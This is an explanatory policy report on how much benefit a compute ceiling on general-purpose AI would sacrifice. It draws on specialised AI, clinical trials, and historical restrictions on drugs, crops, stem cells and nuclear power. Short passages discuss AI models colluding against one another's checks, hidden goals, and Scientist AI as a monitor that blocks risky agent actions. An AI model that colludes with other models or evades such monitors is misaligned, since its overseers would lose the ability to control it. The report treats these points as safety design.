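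AlphaFold's accuracy was tested unusually strictly. Every two years, entrants in a contest called CASP predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can copy the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers consider about 90 roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

The same three conditions give a rough test of where else specialised AI could work.

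| Task | Large, clean dataset? | Defined output? | Quick way to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Yes, decades of records | Yes | Yes, within days |
| Driving | Yes, after millions of miles | Mostly | Mostly, but crashes are rare |
| Finding drug targets | No | Partly | No, trials take years |
| Mathematics | Few proofs in a formal language | Yes, once someone states the conjecture | Yes, in Lean |
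| Legal advice | Partly | No | No |

### Weather and driving

Specialised AI can clearly deliver the benefits in weather forecasting. DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of global weather records from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared it with the centre's best single forecast on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and days ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

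GraphCast involved no language model, so a ceiling on general-purpose AI would probably harm weather forecasting very little. GraphCast did depend on older science, because the European weather centre that supplied its training data uses the equations of the atmosphere to fill the gaps between measurements. Transformer points out that biologists have no such equations for the body.

Driving fits the conditions less neatly. There is no single correct way to cross a junction, but a crash is a clear failure, and a company can count crashes if its cars drive far enough. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities, and 85% fewer that seriously injured anyone.

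The researchers work for Waymo, and serious crashes are so rare that the true reduction could be much smaller than 85%. The taxis also drove in a few mostly sunny cities, so the result is weak evidence about snow or country roads. Still, it looks like more driving data could solve the remaining problems, and Scher and colleagues would let their technical body make exceptions for self-driving vehicles.

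### Drug targets and legal advice

Choosing a drug target doesn't meet the first condition. Cancer is over 200 different diseases, and no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank exists for them. Researchers can't watch a tumour cell become resistant to a drug, because measuring what is inside the cell kills it. Much of the older data is in notebooks and in formats that are hard to combine. Even from a perfect map of protein shapes, researchers couldn't work out which protein to target, and a wrong choice may not become obvious until phase 2 trials.

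Some companies are trying to build the missing datasets. Jory Bell, who invests in biology companies that use AI, told Transformer that he favours those that have found a way to create a dataset where none exists. If they succeed, specialised AI could take over more of this work, though data on how long patients live will always be slow to collect.

Where specialised AI fails a test, a more capable general-purpose model might not do better. It would also lack the data on tumours, although it might choose better experiments to collect them. Capping the capability of general-purpose AI causes a large loss only where specialised AI fails and a more capable general model would have succeeded. Nobody knows whether such a model would have succeeded with drug targets.

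Statutes and judgments are public, but most legal advice is private. Good advice depends on the client's situation, and the client may not learn for years whether it was right. General models can still help because they learned to read and reason from many kinds of text. Many products sold as legal AI are general models connected to a legal database.

Searching a legal database can greatly reduce a model's errors. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal tools in 2024. GPT-4 alone gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 43% of their questions, compared with 17% for Lexis+ AI, which searches legal documents before answering, and 33% for Westlaw's rival tool. Those models are now old, but lawyers could keep making this kind of improvement under a ceiling.

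### Mathematics

Mathematics is the hardest case to judge. The software Lean can check a proof in seconds, but mathematicians had written too few proofs in it to train a system well, so DeepMind generated training data, including 100 million artificial geometry problems with proofs for AlphaGeometry. In January 2024, DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry could solve 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, while GPT-4 solved none.

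In July 2024, AlphaGeometry's successor and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and one problem took three days to solve, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, working in ordinary English and within the contestants' time limit. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, a specialised system for Lean, scored 30 and solved another problem after the deadline. In 2026, general-purpose models proved open research conjectures.

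One reason for the reversal is that a general model can learn from everything mathematicians have written, including informal ideas that never appear in a Lean proof. But laboratories also spent far more on general models than on provers, and trained the general models on mathematics too. The scores therefore don't prove that a system has to be general to be good at mathematics.

Measured by Olympiad scores, the specialised system recovered 30 of 35 points, or 86% of the benefit. The share would be lower in research, because someone had already chosen the Olympiad problems and knew they had solutions. A prover can't choose what to prove, and it can't work in a field whose basic definitions nobody has written in Lean.

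The provers also relied on general-purpose models. DeepMind used its general-purpose model, Gemini, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean so that AlphaProof could practise on them. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its largest prover by further training DeepSeek-V3, another general-purpose model. Under the Scher agreement, developers could still use old general-purpose models in these ways, within the limit on further training, but they would have no new ones.

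The results of 2024 alone wrongly suggested that mathematics could do without general-purpose AI. General models could also pull ahead in other fields where specialised systems now lead. If that is about to happen, a ceiling will sacrifice more benefits than the current scores suggest.

### Tool AI

Aguirre's category of tool AI includes any system that lacks at least one of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so it is broader than specialised AI. AlphaFold is neither general nor autonomous, and a driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. A very capable chatbot that answers questions and takes no actions would also qualify. Companies have already built many such tools and could keep improving them for some time under Aguirre's high training cap.

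The essayist Gwern Branwen made the standard objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). People who use a tool have to carry out its suggestions themselves, so a rival who lets an AI system act will be faster. If a task takes 200 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take 100 minutes, while checking an autonomous system's finished work might take ten. Branwen adds that a system able to choose its own experiments and computations will learn better than one that can't.

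A chatbot is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can prompt the model for the next step, carry it out, return the result to the model and repeat. If the model is good enough, the resulting tool has all three properties.

Aguirre replies that laws rather than markets should decide. Under the strict liability he proposes, the faster product might no longer be the more profitable one. This answers the commercial objection fairly well, but it deals less well with users who add the loop privately, and it doesn't restore the 90 minutes. Tool AI would preserve most of the value of good answers but less of the value of delegating the work.

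### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, set out another design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with a limited budget and then stops. One service might design a bridge, another test the design and a third estimate the cost. The collection becomes "comprehensive" when it includes services that can develop any new service people need. No single system has to pursue long-term goals of its own.

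Richard Ngo and other critics replied that a single system with broad experience would do better than a collection of narrow ones at open-ended work. Running a company, for example, requires noticing which problem matters, and a service that only responds to bounded tasks won't do that. Language models have since strengthened this objection, because the same model now translates, writes software and comments on medical symptoms, which in 2019 might have looked like three separate services.

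In his later writing, Drexler accepts that the parts of a system may be general. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he proposes that some general models suggest plans and others criticise them. People then choose a plan, and other systems carry it out in small, monitored steps. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he argues that developers can make it hard for models to conspire by training them differently and having them check one another. This argument is reasonable if the models do differ, but companies have a financial reason to use copies of one model, which may share the same blind spots.

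Nobody has built the comprehensive version of Drexler's design, although developers do use some models to write and others to review. The design would also be a poor substitute under a strict ceiling, because it is mainly a way to make very capable AI safer. Drexler expects AI services to automate AI research and improve rapidly, which is what the Scher agreement is meant to prevent.

### Scientist AI

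Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants to build a system that understands the world but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. Its world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If a biologist asked whether a protein causes a disease, the system would give a probability and the reasons for it, and could use its uncertainty to propose the most informative experiment.

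The same system could check other AI. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the risk was too high. Bengio and colleagues also hope to use it to design more capable AI safely.

One objection is that good predictions can be turned into actions. If a robotic laboratory automatically performs every experiment that Scientist AI proposes, the laboratory and the AI together are an agent. A prediction can also change events by itself, as when an election forecast affects how people vote.

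Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, reply that agency depends on intelligence, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals, each of which is a matter of degree. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. To stop the system from steering events, Bengio and colleagues would have it predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. They would also train it towards a fixed goal that doesn't depend on what its answers lead people to do.

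These measures address the danger that the system secretly develops goals. They do much less to stop a person from deliberately connecting it to a robotic laboratory, so this design, like tool AI, would need a rule against that. They may also make some answers less useful, such as when a minister asks what will happen if she follows the system's advice, because her question assumes that the system has influence.

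LawZero has had little time to test the idea. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it launched in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. It received a Gates Foundation grant that August, and LawZero (2025) named drug discovery among the fields that could benefit. In July 2026 it published a mathematical argument for the design's safety, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026). Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system, which was still in development. None of this yet shows that Scientist AI would be as useful to a scientist as existing models.

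A compute ceiling could also stop Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become both safer and more accurate with more computing power. But the Scher agreement would probably prohibit a large version unless the technical body made an exception, because Scientist AI would be a general system trained with new methods. Aguirre's proposal would restrict it much less.

### What existing models could still add

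Some of the best evidence on existing models comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship, rather than a doctor. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added simple decision rules for common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, staff followed national guidelines over 90% of the time, up from a national baseline of 40%, though other work to improve quality also contributed.

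Such rules can't cover every problem patients bring to a clinic. Penda therefore built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. AI Consult reads the clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. In Drexler's terms, AI Consult uses a general model to provide a bounded service.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The trial compared about 39,600 visits, and 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Their median visit was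 about three minutes longer. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only about 4%. Clinicians often ignored the red alerts, and the software was slow. Penda sped it up, coached staff and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from over 35% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors tripled. The estimates are imprecise, so some of this improvement may be due to chance. But the model hadn't changed, so a ceiling on AI capability wouldn't have prevented the improvement.

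Fewer errors did not clearly make patients healthier. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a separate randomised trial that tested patient outcomes more directly. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients.

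Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Both differences could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans improved with AI.

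Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Most people who visit a primary care clinic like those in the trial get better whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, so a trial might need over 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit. For the same reason, even a model that gave perfect advice could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

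Clinicians could have made better use of the old model. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20%. The model cost four cents per patient. Clinics could also replace GPT-4o with a newer model. If a ceiling began in December 2026, they could choose from two more years of models than Penda had.

### Does specialised AI depend on general AI?

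Compute is the easiest dependence to check. The table compares the training compute of some scientific models with the limits in the Scher agreement. For AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, it multiplies the reported training time by the maximum speed of the chips, so the true figures are lower. EvolutionaryScale published the figure for ESM3, which designs proteins. For the Arc Institute's Evo 2, which models DNA, the table uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each unit of training data.

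| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | A new model of this size would be |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | At most 7.5 × 10^21 | Allowed without permission |
| GraphCast | At most 2.1 × 10^22 | Close to the line for monitoring |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 1.0 × 10^23 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned without an exception |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without an exception |

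Biologists could keep using ESM3 and Evo 2, which already exist. ESM3 exceeds the limit by only 7%, and if training became three times as efficient each year, a model like Evo 2 could fit under the limit in about nine months. But a successor ten times the size of Evo 2 would need an exception, which either the United States or China might veto for fear that the model could help design a pathogen.

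Larger models seem to perform better in this field. EvolutionaryScale tested how well versions of ESM3 could design proteins that hold particular atoms in the right places. After extra training, the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, solved 65.5% of these tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter version solved 37.4%. A low limit without exceptions could therefore also remove some benefits of specialised AI.

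Shared methods may matter more than compute. Google researchers invented the transformer to translate between languages. The version of AlphaFold that won the 2020 contest used the transformer's central mechanism, attention. It scored 87 on the contest's hardest proteins, while DeepMind's 2018 version, which used methods from image recognition, scored under 60. DeepMind changed much else between the two versions, so attention explains only part of the improvement. AlphaFold 3 later used diffusion, a technique developed for generating pictures.

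The draft by Scher and colleagues permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and materials science, provided it doesn't advance general capabilities. But a faster way to train protein models might also train language models faster, and the technical body would have to decide whether to treat it as research on an application or on general capabilities. The draft also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, which would slow the fall in costs for every field.

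The loss would grow with time. Suppose shared methods and better chips make a field's models twice as efficient each year, and the field's own research multiplies that by 1.5, so efficiency triples each year. If a ban removes the shared part, the models would be 1.5 times as efficient as at the start after one year, instead of 3 times. After five years, they would be 7.6 times as efficient, instead of 243 times. Specialised AI could therefore make up for a short pause much better than for a ceiling that lasts decades.

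### Likely recovery for each benefit

The ratings below are judgments, and they assume a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that starts in December 2026, lasts ten years or more and lets people keep running existing models. "Most" means that specialised AI and existing models would probably deliver over two thirds of what more capable general-purpose AI would have added, and "little" means under a third. Reforms outside AI, such as faster trials, could recover more.

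| Benefit | Likely recovery (judgment) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better weather forecasts | Most | Specialised models already lead and need little compute |
| Safer driving | Most | Companies can collect the data, and the draft allows exceptions |
| Protein shapes and molecule design | Most, if regulators grant exceptions | The data and checks exist, but the largest models exceed the limit |
| Proofs of stated conjectures | Some | Lean checks the answers, but general models have overtaken specialised ones |
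| Choosing research questions | Little | Nobody can define or quickly check a good question |
| Drug targets for complex diseases | Unknown | Both kinds of AI lack data, and better general AI might or might not find a way round that |
| Support for clinicians and lawyers | Some | Existing models reduce errors, but a professional still has to check them |
| Legal advice for people without a lawyer | Little | The user can't catch mistakes, and no specialised substitute exists |
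| Office work without supervision | Little | The work needs both generality and autonomy, which the ceiling would hold at current levels |
| Discoveries nobody has yet imagined | Unknown | Nobody can collect data for a problem before anyone has thought of it |

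## What did earlier restrictions cost, and did other routes make up the loss?

Nobody can yet check an estimate of what people would lose under a ceiling on AI capability. But governments have restricted other useful technologies, and researchers have estimated what people lost as a result. The evidence is strongest for the American drug law of 1962 and Germany's closure of its nuclear plants. It is weaker for the genetically modified crop Golden Rice and for embryonic stem cells.

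### American drugs after 1962

A 1938 law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but usually not that it worked. Applications took effect after 60 days unless the agency stepped in. Senator Estes Kefauver thought these rules let companies use exaggerated claims to sell expensive new drugs, but his bill probably passed only because of thalidomide. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, companies sold thalidomide as a sedative in over 40 countries before doctors linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. From October 1962, companies needed evidence from controlled trials that a drug worked, no drug could go on sale without the FDA's explicit approval, and the agency gained control over how companies tested drugs on people.

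Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, made the best-known estimate of how much the law reduced the number of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a formula that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, the formula gave 41 a year, about 25 more than actually appeared, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

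He then estimated the lost consumer surplus from how a new drug's share of prescriptions changed with its price. The new drugs introduced in a single year were worth $51.9 million a year to consumers before the law and $9.9 million a year after it. Because people use a drug for many years, the $42 million annual gap comes to $420 million for each year's missing drugs, at a discount rate of 10%.

The law also saved people money they would have wasted on drugs that didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if this waste had been common, doctors would have tried many of the older drugs and then stopped prescribing them. But drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962 had the same average market share four years after launch as after one. He also checked the American Medical Association's published reviews. Reading them as harshly as he could, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from those years as ineffective and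 another 8 as no better than something cheaper. The table gives his conclusions in 1970 dollars.

| Effect on consumers of each year under the law | $ million |
|---|---|
| New drugs that never appeared | Loss of 300 to 400 |
| Weaker price competition | Loss of about 50 |
| Less waste on ineffective drugs | Gain of less than 75 |
| Net effect | Loss of 250 to 500 |

The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all American spending on prescription drugs. Peltzman warned readers not to take the figures too literally. His method also doesn't work for the drugs people care about most, those that do exceptional good or exceptional harm. But he argued in separate work that including them would make the law look worse.

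### Was the law to blame?

Peltzman's formula included only the demand for drugs, so he attributed to the law the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list several other possible causes of the decline in new drugs in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. Advances in toxicology would have made testing more thorough and more expensive under any law.

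All of these should have affected Britain too. British companies worked from the same science, and thalidomide had directly affected the country, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the number of new drugs per dollar of research in the two countries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If it would have fallen threefold in the United States without the law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

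In their more careful versions, the increase is 1.8 to 2.3 times, over a third of the total rise in costs. They think this is an underestimate. British rules tightened somewhat in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules, so part of the British fall was probably also due to regulation. Still, the comparison suggests that the law seriously damaged drug development but that Peltzman was wrong to blame it for the entire fall.

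Patients experienced the fall as a "drug lag". The Cato Institute's *Rx: More Regulation or Better Therapies?* describes a University of Rochester study of nine areas of medicine between 1962 and 1979. Three to four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many reached Britain first, often by years. These counts don't directly measure lives lost, because some of the drugs sold only in Britain may not have worked.

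The FDA at first replied that no important drugs were missing. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had been steady for 22 years. Experts did not agree on which drugs were important, but Grabowski and colleagues found that most academic lists showed a decline. New drugs' share of sales also fell. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20% of the market in 1961, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 made up 5.5% in 1971.

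The FDA had a better reply in its review of older drugs. The 1962 law required the agency to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 for safety alone also worked. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, outside experts assessed more than 3,400 of them. The agency eventually concluded that about a third were ineffective, which in practice meant there wasn't substantial evidence that they worked.

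That is far more than the 10% in Peltzman's sample, probably because he counted only new ingredients. Companies had also been introducing about 300 other new products a year, mostly combinations of existing drugs, and that number fell to 94 after the law. The medical association's reviewers were especially critical of combinations. Peltzman left these products out of his main calculation because his data on them gave contradictory results. The law may therefore have saved patients much more money than his table shows.

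The number of people the law protected from dangerous drugs is harder to estimate. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old rules. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, cites two drug researchers who believe the new rules would not have stopped it. But the new rules on testing did address the danger of experimental use. The old rules barely controlled such use, so the manufacturer had already given thalidomide to nearly 20,000 Americans, and the FDA found 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug.

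When a drug was unavailable, most patients had to use an older one or wait a long time. Congress later reduced the delay while still requiring proof that drugs work. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency has committed to review deadlines. By the FDA's account, the argument about drug lag then died down, after 30 years.

### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in countries where poor families eat little besides rice. Golden Rice has added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists announced a prototype in 2000, but governments must approve a genetically modified crop before farmers may grow it. Greenpeace and other groups opposed the rice because they worried about the long-term effects of such crops and the power of large seed companies.

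*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. The paper treats approval as a decision that a government can postpone but can't fully undo, so waiting is rational if the government fears large costs and expects to learn more about them. For the delay to have been rational, those feared costs must have been at least $199 million a year.

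Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice opposition cost $2b and 1.4m 'life years' over 10 years* appears to get its $2 billion by adding up ten years of the costs that a rational government must have expected from approving the rice. Nobody observed India losing that sum, so the life years are the more useful number.

Both numbers depend on the assumption that the rice was ready and needed only India's approval. But the rice of 2002 produced little beta-carotene. Researchers at Syngenta didn't report a much richer version until 2005, and breeders then had to cross it into the varieties that farmers in each region wanted. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion piece that blames the opposition, nevertheless counts the lost years from 2002 and says that only regulatory approval stood in the way.

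The timetable in AgWeb's *Golden Rice Separates Reason, Radicalism* also undermines the assumption. Rob Bertram, who sat on the board that oversees the rice, expected that the first applications for approval might reach regulators in 2016 or early 2017, with about two more years of testing after that. When he gave this estimate, no one had yet applied, so regulators had no application to reject or delay.

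Regulation may still share the blame, because strict rules on field trials slow the breeding that has to come before an application. Opponents can also frighten off funders. But the estimated loss from regulation depends heavily on how much of the delay it caused. If breeders couldn't have supplied a good variety before 2009 under any rules, regulation was responsible for only three of the ten years, or about 420,000 life years if the losses were spread evenly. Wesseler and Zilberman replied to critics in *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?* (2016) and kept their main conclusion that "misguided regulations" had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

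Nobody has convincingly estimated how much harm the delay to Golden Rice avoided. Food regulators in Australia and Canada later judged the rice safe to eat. The Philippines approved it for cultivation in 2021, but a court revoked the permits in 2024, which left little opportunity to measure how much it helps in ordinary use.

Other ways to provide vitamin A existed the whole time. Greenpeace recommended vitamin capsules and adding the vitamin to staple foods. Lomborg (2013), arguing for the rice in *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, puts the cost per life saved in India at $4,300 for capsules and about $2,700 for fortified food. If all 1.4 million lost years came from the deaths of small children who would each have lived another 60 years, that would be about 23,000 children, and capsules could have saved them for roughly $100 million, or $10 million a year.

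The real cost would have been higher, because India already had a capsule programme and the children it missed were probably the hardest to reach. Lomborg also argues that the rice would be cheaper and last longer than repeated handouts. Even so, the sum was small for a national health budget, and the deaths still happened. If the restriction caused them, capsules could in theory have replaced most of the lost benefit but replaced much less, because nobody paid for enough of them.

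### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body, and researchers hoped to grow them into replacement tissue for damaged hearts, eyes and spines. Obtaining them destroys a human embryo. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to groups of cells that already existed, so that taxpayers would not pay for destroying more embryos. How much harm this avoided depends on the moral status of an embryo, which we can't determine from economic estimates.

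The policy was much looser than a ban, because companies, charities and states could still pay for the work. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. President Barack Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that the number of American research papers on human embryonic stem cells fell 35% to 40% below what they would have expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Afterwards, scientists at leading universities and those with foreign partners made up much of it. Fewer papers don't necessarily mean fewer treatments, so we can't infer much from this estimate about how many patients the policy harmed.

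In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka at Kyoto University found a way to make cells very similar to embryonic stem cells without using embryos. They switched on four genes in mouse skin cells, turning them into what they called induced pluripotent stem cells. A year later, Yamanaka's group and James Thomson's group in Wisconsin did the same with human cells. Some supporters of the funding limits felt vindicated, because scientists had found another route.

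The American limits probably contributed little to Yamanaka's discovery. He worked in Japan, where Bush's rule did not apply. He wanted to avoid using embryos, so the moral objection helped motivate his work, but he would have had that motive whatever the US government funded. The limits may have pushed some other scientists towards alternatives, but that effect is harder to measure.

Induced cells also depended on the embryonic stem-cell research they replaced. Takahashi and Yamanaka chose many of their 24 candidate genes because of their role in embryonic stem cells. They grew the induced cells with methods developed for embryonic ones and compared the two to confirm the result. Thomson had been the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, in 1998. If every country had banned all embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, including research on mice, induced cells would probably have arrived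 much later.

Patients had to wait even after the discovery. In 2014, doctors in Japan first transplanted tissue made from induced cells into the eye of a woman who was losing her sight, but they held off treating a second patient after finding mutations in the cells. Two Japanese companies applied in 2025 to sell treatments for Parkinson's disease and heart disease, 19 years after the mouse experiments. Treatments using embryonic cells were slow too, and the first trial for spinal injuries did not start until 2010. So most of the harm from the 2001 limits may not have happened yet. If the limits delayed a treatment by a year, patients lose that year of benefit only once the treatment would otherwise have arrived.

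### German nuclear power

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany immediately shut almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. People still had electricity, so the cost depends on what replaced the nuclear plants. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated what each power plant would have produced if the nuclear ones had kept running, using hourly plant records and a machine learning model.

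Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the nuclear power Germany lost in its phase-out. Coal smoke contains fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. The first version of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of that came from 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020).

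The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. At 2019 exchange rates, that is about a quarter to three quarters of the original $12 billion estimate, which it replaces.

Any such estimate depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life. The first version implies at least $7.6 million per death, and halving that value would have cut the total by about a third. The estimate could also be too high if the phase-out led Germany to build wind and solar farms sooner, because that effect is hard to detect in hourly records from existing plants.

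Germany avoided some nuclear waste and the risk of an accident, but Jarvis concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate that risk to consider the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. If an accident would cost €500 billion, the closures pay for themselves only if they prevent one every 60 to 170 years. About ten reactors closed during the period, so that is one accident every 600 to 1,700 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for over 14,000 reactor-years and had two disasters on the scale of Fukushima, so German plants would have had to be far more dangerous than average for the closures to pay for themselves.

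Consumers also paid more for electricity while most producers earned higher profits, as the industry outlet World Nuclear News reported in *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. Part of the extra cost to consumers was therefore a transfer to producers rather than a loss to society. An analyst who measured only how much electricity Germans used would have put the recovery share close to 100% and missed the deaths caused by the substitute.

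### What carries over to AI

A ceiling on AI capability could cause similar harm that is easy to miss. If a clinic can't get a better model, it may rely on an overworked clinician or an old model that makes more mistakes. Patients would still get appointments, so official statistics might show little change. An estimate of the net cost has to include the harm from those extra mistakes, just as the German estimate had to include the harm from smoke.

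Political pressure to correct a bad restriction may also be weak. The public could see whom thalidomide had harmed, but nobody could identify the patients a missing drug would have saved. Peltzman thought the 1962 law harmed the consumers it was meant to help, yet he saw no sign that the public wanted it changed. According to a Cato Institute essay on drug regulation, policymakers and experts gave attempts to weigh the costs and benefits an "exceedingly chilly reception." The discoveries that more capable AI would have made would be just as hard to identify. Governments that adopt a ceiling would therefore need to plan reviews in advance rather than wait for complaints.

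The size of the losses is much less applicable to AI. A law that halves one industry's output, or moves electricity from nuclear to coal, affects a known set of products, whereas general-purpose AI contributes to many fields at once. The harms that the restrictions are meant to prevent differ even more. An accident at a German reactor would be terrible but limited, whereas supporters of a ceiling on AI want to prevent a catastrophe that could kill everyone. Whether the benefits of restriction outweighed the losses in any of these cases is therefore almost no evidence of whether they would for AI.

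Substitutes would also have fewer places to come from under a ban on general-purpose AI research. Germany could import electricity from its neighbours, and American scientists could work with foreign partners or learn from research in Kyoto. Bush's limits left private research legal, but the ban that Scher and colleagues propose would apply in every country that joined their agreement. If the next useful method depends on the banned research, as induced stem cells depended on research with embryonic ones, no laboratory in those countries could legally find it.

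A worldwide ceiling would also make the loss very hard to measure. Grabowski and colleagues could correct Peltzman only because Britain had a different drug law. With no such comparison, analysts would have to extend the trends from before the ceiling, as Peltzman did, and attribute any shortfall to the ceiling. That method is even less reliable for AI than for drugs, because AI progress was speeding up in 2026 and nobody knows how long that would have lasted.

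Exceptions to the treaty could provide a partial comparison. If its technical body let researchers train a large model for protein design but not one for materials science, economists could compare how the two fields progressed. However, the body would probably grant exceptions in the fields where it expected the most benefit, and those fields might have advanced faster anyway. It could reduce this bias by choosing at random among equally safe applications. Even then, the comparison would measure only what specialised models add, and economists would still have to extrapolate to estimate the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI.

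## How long a delay would be worth its cost?

A ceiling is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes, and comparing the two requires a common unit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses years of life. He counts only people alive now and asks when launching superintelligence would be best for them. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

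His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person can expect another 40 years. If the launch succeeds, life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of failure, x, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be 33%.

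These limits apply only when the alternative is never going ahead. A patient who would accept surgery with a 50% death rate if it were their only chance might still prefer to wait a year for a better surgeon.

### The best time to launch

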